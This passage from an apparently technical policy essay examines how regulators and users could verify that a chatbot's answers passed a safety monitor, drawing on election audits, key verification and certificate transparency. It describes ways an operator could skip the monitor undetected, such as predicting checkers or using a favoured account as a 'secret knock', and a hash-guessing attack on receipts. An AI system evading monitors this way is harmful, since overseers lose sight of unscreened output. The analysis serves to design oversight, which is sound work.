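When scr is tiny, this is very close to 1 − e^(−Nscr), where Nscr is the expected number of effective detections.

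The medicines chatbot answers 100,000 questions a day, or 10 million in 100 days. Suppose 0.1% of these answers, or 10,000, skip the monitor.

| Share checked (c) | Number of checks | Reported and believed (r) | Expected effective detections | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 63% |

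In the first row, a sample of 1,000 answers contains one unscreened answer on average, but the chance of finding at least one is only 63%, because some samples contain two or more and 37% contain none. With 10,000 checks, detection is almost certain, provided that the regulator believes the reports.

The result depends on the number of checks, Nc, and hardly at all on the size of the service. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, makes the same point about computers that print voters' ballots. About 300 audits give a 95% chance of catching a machine that alters 1% of ballots, however many people vote. A chatbot with a billion answers therefore needs no more checks than one with 10 million, although skipping the monitor for 0.1% of a billion answers leaves a million unscreened. Larger gaps take far fewer checks to find. If the operator skipped the monitor for a tenth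 of its answers, 30 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one unscreened answer.

The independence assumption can easily fail. Suppose ten enthusiasts make all 1,000 checks, 100 each, and the operator skips the monitor for every request from one account in a thousand. The expected number of failed checks is still one, but the chance that any of the ten has an affected account is only 1%. The regulator's responses to different reports can also be linked. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it takes users' reports seriously, and otherwise it ignores them all, the chance in the last row falls from 63% to 10%.

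### What a clean sample shows

Now suppose somebody checks n randomly chosen answers and every receipt is valid. If the operator skipped a share s, the chance of this result would be (1 − s)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for s gives approximately

s = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

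If 3,000 random checks find no unscreened answers, the checker can say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.1% of all answers skipped screening. If the share were higher, fewer than one in twenty samples of that size would contain no unscreened answers. That limit still allows for nearly 10,000 unscreened answers out of 10 million. Lowering it to 100 answers would take 300,000 checks.

A regulator who knows only that no one has complained knows less than this. If users made 3,000 checks but only one failure in ten would have reached the regulator, the absence of complaints puts the skipped share below 1%, not 0.1%. *Missing data as data* gives a similar example, in which no reports of burglary from 99% of a city's people are much better evidence than no reports from 10%.

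The checks also have to be a random sample of the traffic, and checks by volunteers are not random. Users who choose to check probably know more about computers than most, use developers' tools more often, and ask fewer of the questions that a monitor is meant to catch. Their 3,000 clean receipts support a limit only for traffic like their own. An operator could stop screening its entire phone app without affecting any of those receipts. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance supports the rule of three but advises against using rates of voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

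The rule also works for subgroups. If the regulator wants the 0.1% limit to hold separately for the phone app, the website and the developers' interface, it needs 3,000 random checks of each.

### When the operator can predict the checks

In the formula, c must be the probability that a user checks an answer that skipped the monitor. An operator who can guess which users will check can make c much lower than the average check rate by skipping the monitor for the others.

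In the third row of the table, 10,000 checks give a 99.995% chance of detection. But the operator might identify a fifth of its traffic as coming from likely checkers, who make 95% of the checks. It could then screen all of their answers and take its 10,000 omissions from the other 8 million, where users make only 500 checks. The expected number of detections would fall from ten to about 0.6, and the chance of at least one would fall to 46%. That chance would be 12% if the likely checkers made 99% of the checks, and zero if they made all of them, however many checks that was.

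Operators can use each account's age, payment details and past complaints to guess which users will check. If a service supplies receipts only on request, the operator doesn't need to guess. Users of the Telegram bot that Jin and colleagues built, for example, ask for proof in the chat, typically after reading the reply. If a screening service worked this way, the operator could screen only the answers that users checked, and every check would pass.

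Making every receipt in advance and letting users download it later is safer, but it can still reveal which users check their receipts. Phala's *Receipts and sessions* explains that a completed answer comes with the receipt's identifier, and the customer can then fetch the receipt only with the same API key she used for the question. This keeps other customers from reading her receipt, but it also lets the service record who downloads receipts and who never does. Screening receipts delivered this way would have the same weakness.

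The operator should therefore send the complete receipt with every answer, before it can know whether anyone will check. The user's software can then verify the receipt on her device without telling anyone. The software should also download the attestation and the regulator's list routinely, because downloading them only before a check would reveal that a check was coming.

### The Benaloh challenge

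Designers of electronic voting systems had already worked out why this order matters. Benaloh (2006), in *Simple Verifiable Elections*, considers a machine that encrypts a voter's choices to keep them secret. The voter can't read the encrypted ballot, so a rigged machine could encrypt a vote for a different candidate. His solution, now called the Benaloh challenge, works like this:

1. The voter makes her choices, and the machine produces an encrypted ballot that it can no longer change.
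2. Only then does the machine ask whether she wants to cast this vote.
3. If she says yes, the machine signs the ballot, which makes it valid.
4. If she says no, the machine reveals the data needed to decrypt the ballot. She can check that it contains her choices, but she can't cast it and has to make a new one.

The machine commits itself in step 1, before it can detect whether the voter will check. If it also cannot identify her, it can do no better than cheat at random. Benaloh expected few voters to carry out step 4, but cited C. A. Neff's finding that an election needs very little auditing. Benaloh wrote that if a thousand random audits in a large election all succeed, the announced tally is very probably within 0.5% of the true one. The detection formula gives a similar result: if 0.5% of the ballots were wrong, a thousand audits would have a 99.3% chance of finding one.

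Benaloh (2007), in *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing*, warned that the method is "somewhat fragile". If the machine can guess better than chance who will audit, that is enough to cast doubt on an election, so his design hides voters' identities from the machine and cuts it off from outside communication. A chatbot's operator usually knows whose account each question comes from, which makes user checks weaker than Benaloh's audits. Receipts are stronger in another respect, because a user can check the same answer she relies on, while a voter has to discard the ballot she audits and never sees inside the one she casts.

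Voting researchers still build on the challenge, for example in *Audit-or-Cast* (2026), but they have disagreed about how often a voter should audit. Chris Culnane and Vanessa Teague modelled the challenge as a game and concluded that election authorities could not give voters a sensible strategy. Jamroga (2023), in *Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge*, argues that authorities can tell voters to audit at random, at a fixed and fairly low rate, and let the attacker respond to that rate. In his example, the attacker loses four times as much from a failed attempt as from a successful one they would gain. If a voter may audit at most once and does so slightly more than one time in six, the attacker's best choice is to encrypt her first ballot honestly and cheat only on a second, which she can't audit. Since she usually casts the first, her vote usually counts as she intended. The necessary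 rate falls as the penalty rises. Jamroga admits that his assumption of a large penalty needs better support.

The regulator can set the penalty for skipping screenings. If each screening costs a tenth of a cent, an operator saves only $10 by skipping 10,000 of them, and even a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine should deter it. To save much money, it would have to skip a large share of screenings, which a few dozen spot-checks would reveal. An operator is more likely to skip a small number when each omission is worth a lot to it, such as when a valuable customer wants unscreened answers. Deterring those omissions takes a larger fine or many more checks.

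### Covert tests and automatic checks

Random checks depend on users remembering to do them, and Jamroga cites evidence that voters seldom audit their ballots. The regulator could instead send test questions through accounts that look like ordinary users'. At 30 questions a day, it would have 3,000 checks after 100 days. It would also have little reason to doubt its own staff's reports, especially if the staff recorded each exchange, so r would be close to 1. Wallach describes a similar precaution in elections, where officials can film the people testing a voting machine to distinguish the testers' typing errors from altered votes.

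Covert tests work only if the operator can't recognise them. Wallach points out that a rigged voting machine could behave perfectly in tests before the election and start cheating on election day. It could also cheat only after a "secret knock", an input so odd that no tester would think of it. A chatbot operator could use a favoured customer's account number as the knock, and tests from other accounts would never trigger the cheating.

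Philip Stark argues against such audits on the grounds that an attacker can target a narrow group, such as slow voters or those who use accessibility features, and that auditors would have to test every such group. In response, Wallach proposes writing test scripts from past election records so that the testers' choices, speed and timing resemble those of real voters. He considers this a manageable engineering problem, but his own figures support part of Stark's objection. In his example from Texas, 300 audits across a county with 1.2 million ballots would have only about a 40% chance of catching 2,000 altered ballots in one town.

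The regulator would need accounts with plausible histories and a realistic mix of questions, since thirty new accounts asking only about maximum doses would stand out. It would also need extra tests for the questions that worry it most. Even then, it could test only the channels it can join, which would normally exclude those used by the operator's staff and contractors.

Wallach's ideal auditor would look over the shoulders of randomly chosen voters, observing real behaviour without having to imitate it. He accepts that this is impossible in a polling station. Software on a user's device can do something very similar by checking receipts, and it is fast enough to check them all. If half of all users had such software and the operator couldn't tell which half, skipping the monitor for ten answers would give a 99.9% chance that at least one check failed. If the operator could tell, it could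 skip the monitor for users without the software and no check would fail.

Existing tools do only part of this. Cohere supplies a program that checks the attestation on every connection, but the customer's application has to verify the certificate for each response. Phala's Private AI Proxy checks every receipt, but according to Phala's *Verify a Response*, it has to fetch each one with the customer's key, so the service could work out which customers use the program. Automatic checking would protect other users too if popular apps from independent developers included it by default. It would still miss people who avoid such apps because they don't want screening, so the regulator needs other records to find those omissions.

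### How false alarms hide true ones

Some properly screened answers fail the check anyway, because a connection drops or a server reformats the text. If f is the share of screened answers that fail this way, and every unscreened answer fails, the share of failed checks that are genuine omissions is

s / (s + f(1 − s)).

With s at 0.1% and f at 1%, 9% of alarms are true, or about ten false alarms for every true one. Checking more answers increases true and false alarms by the same factor, so this share doesn't change. A regulator who investigated the first five reports and found a network fault each time might understandably ignore the sixth, which would lower r for everyone.

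A good record in testing doesn't rule this out. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) considers a medical test for a rare condition. The test had given no false positives in 13,000 cases, but by the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3 in 13,000. At that rate, a positive result would have only a 1.7% chance of being right.

More checks help if the regulator counts total failures instead of judging each one separately. Wallach suggests doing this with spoiled ballots, which voters hand back because something on them is wrong. If voters normally spoil 1% of 200,000 ballots, officials expect 2,000, and 74 more than that would be statistically significant. With the same 1% rate of false alarms, 10,000 receipt checks would produce about 100 false alarms and 10 genuine omissions, but the regulator would need about 17 failures beyond the expected false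 alarms for a significant result. With 100,000 checks, it would need about 52 extra failures, and there would be about 100 genuine omissions.

This method requires the regulator to know the normal failure rate, which the operator can influence. If a service often lost receipts, its normal rate would be high and its deliberate omissions would be hard to detect. The regulator could set a maximum failure rate and treat anything above it as a breach, whatever the cause. If that reduced false alarms to one in 10,000 screened answers, 91% of failed checks would be genuine omissions, so each failed check would be worth investigating.

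## Will users check, and will anyone act on their reports

Spot-checks are useful only if people make them and somebody acts on the failures. No published study appears to have tested whether people check AI screening receipts. Papers such as Jin and colleagues' explain how users can verify the evidence, but verification still depends on users choosing to do it.

The closest evidence comes from voters who can check their ballots, people who can compare encryption keys in messaging apps, and web browsers that check certificates for their users. People who check for themselves have to know that the check exists, do it, understand what a failure means, and report it.

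### Voters with altered ballots

In many American polling places, voters choose candidates on a touch screen, and the machine prints a paper ballot that they carry to a scanner. A hacked machine could print a different choice, and only the voter knows what she chose. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, by Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, reports a test of whether voters would notice. In 2019, the researchers set up a mock polling place at two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and told 241 participants that they were trying out a new kind of voting machine. The ballot had 13 races from the city's 2018 election, and the machines altered one race on every printout.

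Ninety-one participants got no encouragement to check. An observer saw 36 of them look at the printout for at least two seconds. Seven described the error correctly in a survey afterwards, and six (6.6%) reported it to a poll worker.

The other 150 participants got various kinds of help:

| Help given | People | Looked at the ballot | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
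| A reminder at check-in to review the ballot | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| At the scanner: "the paper ballot is the official record of your vote" | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| At the scanner: a question about whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the statement about the official record | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the question about reviewing | 21 | 95% | 86% |

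The sign and the early reminder made no measurable difference. Reminders worked better after the ballot had been printed, when the voter had something to check. The impressive 86% result comes from only 21 people, who were following a random list of candidates the researchers had given them. Real voters would have to write their own lists.

People can find errors on printed ballots if they look properly, but many don't look. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum et al., 2022), participants had to compare altered ballots with the lists they had used to vote, and they made only four mistakes in 1,440 contests. An earlier paper, *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020), is subtitled "Can They? Mostly, They Can. Do They? Mostly, They Don't." Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study of a real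 polling place, where half the voters did not inspect their ballots and the rest spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests.

Software that compares the full hashes every time would avoid this kind of carelessness, but somebody still has to install it and respond when it finds a mismatch.

### Estonia's internet voters

Estonia lets people vote over the internet, and since 2013 they have been able to verify their votes. A phone app downloads the voter's encrypted vote from the server and shows the number of the candidate it contains. The voter then checks whether that is the candidate she chose.

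Heiberg, Parsovs and Willemson, in *Log Analysis of Estonian Internet Voting 2013–2014*, counted these checks in the server's records. In the 2013 local elections, 4,542 of 133,808 internet voters (3.39%) tried to verify their vote. In the 2014 European election, 4,250 of 103,151 (4.12%) did. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) reports in *I-voting* that nearly 10% verified in the 2024 European election, the highest rate so far. RIA's *Situation in cyberspace* (2025) reports that more than 270,800 people voted online in the October 2025 local elections but gives no verification rate.

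Checking a random 10% of a chatbot's answers would be plenty. If the medicines chatbot sent 10,000 unscreened answers, users would check about 1,000 of them, and those checks would fail. But an Estonian verifies one vote at each election, while a chatbot user might have to check a dozen answers a day. Even if 10% of users sometimes checked, they might check far fewer than 10% of answers.

Women were underrepresented among the Estonians who verified their votes. They cast slightly more than half of the internet votes in both elections but made up only 32% of verifiers in 2013 and 26% in 2014. Patterns like this would help an operator predict who will check their receipts.

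### Comparing keys in messaging apps

WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that the company running the service can't read them. But each phone gets the other person's key from the company's server, so whoever controls the server could substitute their own key and read everything. To rule this out, two users can compare a long number, which Signal calls a safety number, on their screens or scan a code on each other's phones.

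In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) tested 36 pairs of participants, mostly students and their friends, on WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. One person had to get a credit card number from the other, after making sure that it was really their friend and that nobody else could read the messages. The first 12 pairs were told only that the app should have ways to help. Two of these pairs found and completed the key comparison in at least some of the apps, and the success rate across all three apps was 14%. The others made video calls, recognised each other's voices or asked questions that only the friend could answer. These methods can confirm who the friend is, but not that the server can't read the messages.

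Another 24 pairs first read a few slides explaining that each person has a key and that both must see the same one. They succeeded 79% of the time, with rates ranging from 63% in Messenger to 96% in Viber, which guided users through the comparison during a phone call. Even with the slides, pairs took an average of 3.2 minutes to find the comparison and another 7.8 minutes to complete it.

That study tested whether people could make the comparison, not whether they would notice a wrong key. Vaziripour and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of Signal by Schröder and colleagues, which found that users were vulnerable to active attacks. Of its 28 participants, all computer scientists, four clicked through the warning, eight couldn't find the comparison, and only seven successfully verified the other person.

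Better design helped only partly. Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal*, added prompts to Signal and simplified the comparison. In a test with 30 pairs, people found and completed the comparison faster than in the original app, but many still didn't understand its purpose. Vaziripour, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *I Don't Even Have to Bother Them!*, partly automated the check using people's social media accounts and tested it with 42 participants. Haring, Tiefenau and colleagues (2024) point out that this study found good usability but never simulated an attack.

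Messaging companies have since begun to automate the comparison so that users don't have to read numbers to each other. Under *key transparency*, which WhatsApp introduced in 2023, the company keeps users' keys in an append-only directory, and the phone confirms that the key it received is there. Outsiders can check that the company hasn't rewritten the directory, much as witnesses do for a transparency log.

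### Where people drop out

*Knowing that the check exists.* In the Michigan experiment, 11 of the 30 people who voted beneath a sign about checking didn't notice the sign. Others assumed they had finished voting when they left the touch screen. One told a poll worker, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right." In the messaging study, a few slides raised the success rate more than any difference between the apps did. A chatbot user has even less reason to suspect there is something to check, because the answer looks complete without a receipt.

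Michigan participants who noticed the error took an average of 121 seconds between printing their ballot and submitting it, compared with 43 seconds for those who didn't. Few people would spend an extra minute checking a receipt for every chatbot answer.

Users may not understand what a failed check means. In the Michigan survey, 44 participants wrote that something on their ballot had changed, and five of them thought they might have made the mistake themselves. A wrong candidate's name is easier to understand than a message that two hashes differ, which means nothing to most people. A failed receipt check also often has a harmless cause.

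Users who find a problem may not report it. Three Michigan participants said they wouldn't know what to do about a wrong ballot in a real election. In Estonia in 2013, 33 voters got an error message on their first attempt to verify, and the electoral committee received no complaints. Nearly all of these errors were harmless, because the voters had waited too long or had since voted again, but the voters may not have known that. In 2014, four people called the support centre because a bug in the iPhone app kept it from finding their votes. The developers released a corrected version during the election.

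In the Michigan group that got no help, 55 of the 91 people didn't look at their ballots, and most of those who looked missed the error. But the number who reported the error was nearly as high as the number who described it in the survey. If screening receipts followed the same pattern, checking them automatically would prevent most unreported failures. Users would still need help interpreting a failed check and somewhere to report it.

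### How browsers check certificates

Web browsers already make a similar check automatically. Each website presents a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority confirms which key belongs to that web address. A careless or hacked authority could issue a certificate to someone who doesn't control the site. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs so that others can find the bad ones. A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to include it, and the website passes the SCT on to the browser.

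*Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements* explains that Chrome began enforcing Certificate Transparency in July 2018. If a publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April of that year has no signed certificate timestamp (SCT), the user gets a connection error, even if she doesn't know that the logs exist. Because the rule applied only to new certificates, older ones kept working and websites had time to adapt.

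A log could still break its promise, so Chrome also audits a sample of the SCTs it receives. This began with users who had opted in to Chrome's Enhanced Safe Browsing, which gives stronger protection but shares more data with Google. DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, announced a plan to extend it to everyone who hadn't turned Safe Browsing off. He set out the resulting rules in October 2023, in a discussion that began with Wang (2022), *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*:

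| Safe Browsing setting | Does Chrome audit a sample? | What Chrome sends to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Off | No | Nothing |
| Standard (the default) | Yes | A lookup that partly hides which SCT it concerns. If Google should know the SCT but doesn't, Chrome also sends the certificate, its SCTs and the site's name |
| Enhanced | Yes | The certificate, its SCTs and the site's name for every sampled connection |

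Users who keep the standard setting can also opt in to full reports separately. This option is off by default in the source code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

Chrome samples one connection in 10,000 for auditing, a rate that Chris Thompson of the Chrome team confirmed in November 2024 in reply to Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*. He added that most users would make few or no audits, but that the audits had still found certificates missing from logs, most recently from the Sabre log. DeBlasio wrote in the same discussion that auditing at this rate works for detecting unintended faults but not targeted attacks.

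A chatbot app that checked one receipt in 10,000 would have the same limits. With enough users, its checks would soon reveal that a monitor had broken down, but they would probably miss an operator who skipped the monitor for one customer. Chrome keeps its sampling rate low partly to limit traffic to Google's servers and partly because each lookup reveals something about what the user has read. Receipts pose less of a problem because the user's software can verify every one on her device and needs to sample only the lookups in a public log.

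### Proving that no receipt came

Suppose the user's software finds a failure and she complains to the regulator. She has a strong case if she has a receipt marked "blocked" and an answer that matches its hash. Only the monitor could have signed the receipt, and she could hardly have guessed the wording of a long answer if the operator had never released it.

A mismatch is weaker evidence. A user might say that the chatbot told her to take eighty tablets, while the operator says that it sent "eight" and she changed the word. Saving the encrypted connection doesn't settle the question, because both ends have the same encryption key and she could have encrypted a false answer herself.

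If no receipt came, she can't prove it. The operator can say that she deleted it or that the exchange never took place. Bernhard and colleagues describe the same difficulty in elections. Officials have no practical way to prove that a machine misprinted a ballot, and the voter may be mistaken or lying. Someone trying to discredit an election could recruit people to make false reports. A competitor of the medicines company could likewise recruit people to falsely report missing receipts.

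Bernhard and colleagues therefore treat each complaint as a sign that something might be wrong, and consider how many complaints should trigger a response. As examples, they suggest opening an investigation if 0.1% of voters complain, and something as drastic as a new election if 1% do. These thresholds would be much too high for receipts. If the medicines chatbot skipped the monitor for 0.1% of its answers and 6.6% of the affected users complained, as in Michigan, the regulator would get 660 complaints for every 10 million answers, which is less than 0.01%.

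A better solution is to establish separately whether the monitor issued a receipt and whether the operator sent the answer. The regulator could require every receipt to appear in a transparency log within a minute, so that an auditor with a complete copy of the log can confirm that one is missing. The operator could also sign every answer, together with the user's question and nonce, with its ordinary company key, much as issuers do in Guan's AEX format. An answer with the operator's signature but no receipt in the log would then prove an omission, and the user wouldn't have to prove that she never received a receipt.

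A dishonest operator could leave unscreened answers unsigned, so the user's software should refuse to display unsigned answers. The user still couldn't prove that the operator had cheated, but the unscreened answer wouldn't reach her.

An independent company that relays the traffic could also act as a witness. If a hospital's gateway recorded forty answers arriving without receipts, the operator could still accuse the hospital of lying, but a regulator would probably take the hospital more seriously than it would an anonymous user.

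The regulator can use a complaint to decide where to look, even if the complaint has no signature or witness to back it up. If several people report missing receipts in the phone app late at night, the regulator can send its own test questions through that app at that hour. Bernhard and colleagues recommend that election officials collect problem reports centrally, record the details, and take each one seriously even when the voter thinks she made the mistake. They also advise officials to decide in advance what they will do if many reports arrive. A chatbot regulator would need similar arrangements, including staff who can look up a receipt while the user still has her copy of the exchange.

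### Checking by default

The most promising remedy for low rates of checking is to build the check into software people already use. Bernhard and colleagues cite research on phishing (fake messages that try to steal passwords) in which people were far more likely to heed a warning that interrupted them than one they could ignore. An app that withheld any answer that lacked a valid receipt would go further than a warning, as Chrome does when it refuses to connect to a site.

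Someone other than the operator has to write this app, because users who saw a green tick in the operator's own app would still have to trust the operator. An independent app needs the operator's permission to connect, and its developer has to publish the code so that others can inspect it.

Even then, users have to trust how the app reaches their phones. In a 2025 Supreme Court of Estonia case about voting by phone, one argument was that voters can't independently verify an app downloaded from Google Play or the App Store. RIA also lists the need for a way to verify the phone voting app among six medium-level risks. An independent receipt-checking app would have the same weakness, although an attacker would have to compromise that app or the store as well as the chatbot.

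A browser is well placed to check receipts because, unlike code on a web page, it can see which key the server is using. Browser makers would need a common receipt format and access to the regulator's list. They might also have a conflict of interest. Google makes both Chrome and the Gemini chatbot, so Chrome would be checking one of Google's own products. A browser also can't help people who use a chatbot's phone app.

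An *enterprise gateway* is probably the easiest place to start. A hospital that routes its staff's questions through its own server could verify every receipt, save the texts and withhold any answer whose receipt failed. It could have its technical staff investigate failures and write penalties into its contract with the operator. But this would protect only the hospital's own traffic, and a customer that found the monitor annoying could turn the checks off. Public checks may not cover such private systems. Chrome, for example, neither requires nor audits SCTs for certificates that depend on an organisation's own root certificate.

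The user's software can also delegate some of the checking. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service with a built-in program that checks the evidence from the GPU. The language model starts only if this check succeeds. The service's attestation covers the checking program, so the user's software can verify that attestation instead of interpreting the GPU's evidence itself.

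For now, such software would have nothing to check on most chatbots. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, found that cloud companies already sell the necessary hardware but haven't built attested inference into the products people use. Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock didn't offer it through their model APIs, and Anthropic and OpenAI didn't document any confidential inference. The review considers this a near-term problem and expects that companies could meet a legal requirement within two to three years by adapting existing systems. Beyond attested inference, a screening receipt would also require the monitor and its signed verdict.

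### A few expert checkers

Most web users have never heard of certificate logs, and a small number of specialists watch the logs for them. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a program that checks whether the logs are available, contain the certificates their operators promised to include, and remain consistent. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling the problems it finds and aim to respond within 24 hours. According to Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, the logging system has revealed problems at a large number of certificate authorities, including many that the authorities hadn't known about.

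A few experts are enough to catch bad certificates for everyone because the certificate logs are public. Parts of a screening system could work the same way. One competent team could repeat the regulator's build of the wrapper and check that the transparency log is consistent. If the team found an unapproved monitor, every user would benefit.

Experts can't check the painkiller answer, because only the user and the operator have the text. Receipts for the experts' own questions don't show how the operator treats other people. Expert checks therefore work best alongside software that verifies each user's receipts on her own device.

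Experts also need someone with the power to act on their reports. Google can make Chrome stop trusting a log. A university that found an unapproved monitor could only publish its findings and hope the regulator read them, unless the regulator had agreed to investigate such reports within a fixed time.

### Paid checkers and rewards

Payment could give people a reason to check. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which an operator runs AI models, puts down a deposit, and publishes a signed receipt with the hashes of each input and output. If somebody challenges a result, the model is run again by a network of verifiers, also backed by deposits. The operator must use one type of GPU and fixed software so that the second run gives exactly the same result.

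A monitor built this way would let auditors settle disputes about verdicts, including borderline ones. They would need access to the question and answer to rerun the classifier. A challenge starts from a receipt that the operator has published, so this method wouldn't find an exchange that never got a receipt.

If the regulator rewards people for reporting missing receipts, it should pay only for evidence that others can verify, such as an answer signed by the operator that has no matching receipt in the log. If it paid $50 for every report, somebody could ask ten questions, delete the ten receipts and claim $500. Fines could fund the rewards. A reward might persuade an employee or contractor to report an unscreened channel, but probably not a customer who values unscreened access more than the reward.

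The regulator could also pay professional auditors to run its covert tests. They should receive the same fee whatever they find, so they have no reason to invent failures. The regulator should choose them itself, because auditors the operator could dismiss would have a reason to overlook failures.

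## What receipts cost in privacy, and how to reduce it

A published receipt can reveal what a user asked, even though it contains hashes instead of the question and the answer. Anyone who can guess the question can confirm the guess from its hash. People ask a medicines chatbot many short, common questions, which are easy to guess. Publishing the receipt for a long and unusual question is nearly harmless.

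### Guessing a question from its hash

Suppose an insurer downloads the public log of the chatbot's receipts, which holds 10 million of them after 100 days. It lists 200 common medicines and 50 ways of asking about each, such as how many tablets to take or whether to mix them with alcohol. This gives 10,000 candidate questions. The insurer's software puts each candidate into canonical JSON, hashes it, and looks for the result among the receipts. One candidate is

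`{"question":"How many painkiller tablets can I take in a day?"}`

Its hash is `4f9a…c21e`, which matches the `request_hash` in the woman's receipt, so the insurer knows what that receipt's owner asked.

An ordinary computer can easily compute a million hashes a second, so hashing the whole list takes a hundredth of a second. The insurer does this only once and can then compare the hashes with every receipt in the log. If one question in five is on the list, the insurer learns the text of two million questions, though it still has to find out who asked them.

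A match has to be exact, so a spelling mistake would protect a question until the insurer added that mistake to its list. Personal details protect less than people might expect. To find "I am 34 and took 12 paracetamol tablets", the insurer could try all one million combinations of 100 ages, 50 quantities and 200 medicines in one second.

Chueayen warns about this attack and tells deployers to treat the request hash as "potentially personal data" and apply their own data-protection controls. That is hard to reconcile with publishing the hash in a log that never deletes anything. Kamimura's format forbids storing the prompt but requires its hash. To reduce the risk, Kamimura suggests restricting who can query the records, limiting how fast they can do so, and deleting records after a time. None of these measures protects records that somebody has already downloaded.

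The answer's hash can also reveal the question. The insurer can ask the chatbot its 10,000 questions and hash the replies. If the chatbot gives stock answers to common questions, many of those hashes will match the ones in receipts.

### Mixing in a secret value

The user's software can prevent guessing by generating two secret random values, s and t, and sending them to the wrapper with the question. The wrapper then computes

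request_hash = H(s, question)

response_hash = H(t, answer)

If s is 128 bits long, the insurer has to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values for each candidate question. At a trillion guesses a second, that would take about 10¹⁹ years.

The nonce can't replace s and t, because the receipt contains it. Guan mixes the nonce into the request hash, but this stops only attackers who don't have the whole signed record. Anyone who has the record can read the nonce and add it to each guess. The values s and t therefore have to stay out of the receipt. Guan's hash of an ordinary, non-streamed answer includes no random value.

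The user's software must save both values with her texts, because she needs them to show that the receipt belongs to her exchange. The wrapper should erase its copies after signing. Having two values lets her give an auditor t and the answer without revealing the question, although the answer may make the question obvious. If the operator also wants to use receipts to defend itself, it needs its own copies, and anyone who stole them could start guessing again.

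For issuers that want pseudonymity, Chueayen suggests a simpler method, a *keyed hash* that uses one secret key for every request. Chueayen acknowledges in the draft that third parties then can't recompute the hash offline. This is a serious loss for a screening receipt, because the user is one of those third parties. Anyone who stole the key could also test guesses against every question in the log, and two people who ask the same question still get the same hash.

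### What the other fields reveal

The example receipt records the time to the second. At 100,000 answers a day, the monitor signs just over one receipt a second, so a colleague who saw the woman send her question a few seconds after 09:14 could narrow the log down to a handful of receipts. An internet provider with connection records could do the same for all its customers. Rounding the public time to the hour would put her receipt among about 4,000 others, and her own copy could keep the exact time for checking freshness.

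Links between receipts make this worse, since identifying one identifies the rest. Kamimura's records can include a session identifier and a hash of the account. If that is a plain hash of an email address, anyone with a list of addresses can guess it, just as they could guess a question. Kamimura recommends pseudonymous identifiers, with a separate, restricted table showing whom they belong to. In *Notarized Agents*, every receipt carries an unencrypted hash of the access token that the AI agent used. Anyone can group receipts by token, and anyone who has the token can find all of its receipts. The example receipt has no account field and is better without one. Its `policy_hash` could still identify a customer if the operator has written special rules for that customer, such as a hospital.

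Signed statements about edits reveal more than their signers may intend. Guan notes that the statements can show which intermediaries took part, which policy labels those intermediaries applied, and that the final answer differs from the original. If a hospital's gateway signs a statement labelled "patient names removed", a reader learns that the original answer contained patients' names.

The verdict is the most sensitive field. A "blocked" receipt is signed evidence that a safety system flagged someone's request, and Kamimura's refusal records can add a category and a confidence score. His suggested categories include self-harm, terrorism and child abuse material. Classifiers often flag harmless requests, as Llama Guard 3 did. A father whose daughter has just swallowed some tablets could ask what dose would kill a toddler and end up with a permanent record marked "self-harm, 0.94". The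 public log should therefore leave out categories and scores, and preferably the verdict too. The user's own copy can include all three, since the user may need them to challenge the decision.

### Receipts as evidence against the user

Anyone can fake a chat transcript, so people can plausibly deny a real one unless it comes with receipts. Suppose a woman's husband copies her chat history and its receipts from a shared tablet and presents them in a custody dispute. She could otherwise say that he invented the questions, but the receipts let the court confirm that the monitor examined exactly those words. The receipts don't show who typed the words, but only a few people may use the tablet.

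This same property would let her prove that the chatbot recommended eighty tablets. Somebody who copied all her files could show any evidence that she could show to a court. Her software can make copying harder by keeping s and t in the phone's protected storage, and can delete them after a period she chooses. Once no copies remain, nobody can connect the receipt to the text. Kamimura recommends a related technique, *crypto-shredding*, in which deleting a key makes the data it protects unusable.

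### Looking up a receipt privately

Sending the receipt with every answer keeps the operator from learning who checks, and it also protects privacy. If users had to download receipts separately, a user who downloaded one old receipt the day after a hospital visit would reveal something about her health to the operator.

Her software may also check that the receipt is in the public log. If it queries the log for that receipt, the log's operator can link the receipt to her IP address. Chrome's certificate audits could similarly reveal which sites a user visits, so by default Chrome sends Google only the first part of the hash of a certificate's timestamp. Google returns all the hashes it knows that start with that part, and Chrome checks them for the full hash on the user's device.

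In a log of 10 million receipts, a 16-bit prefix would match about 150. The reply would be roughly five kilobytes, and the log's operator would learn only that the user's receipt was one of those 150.

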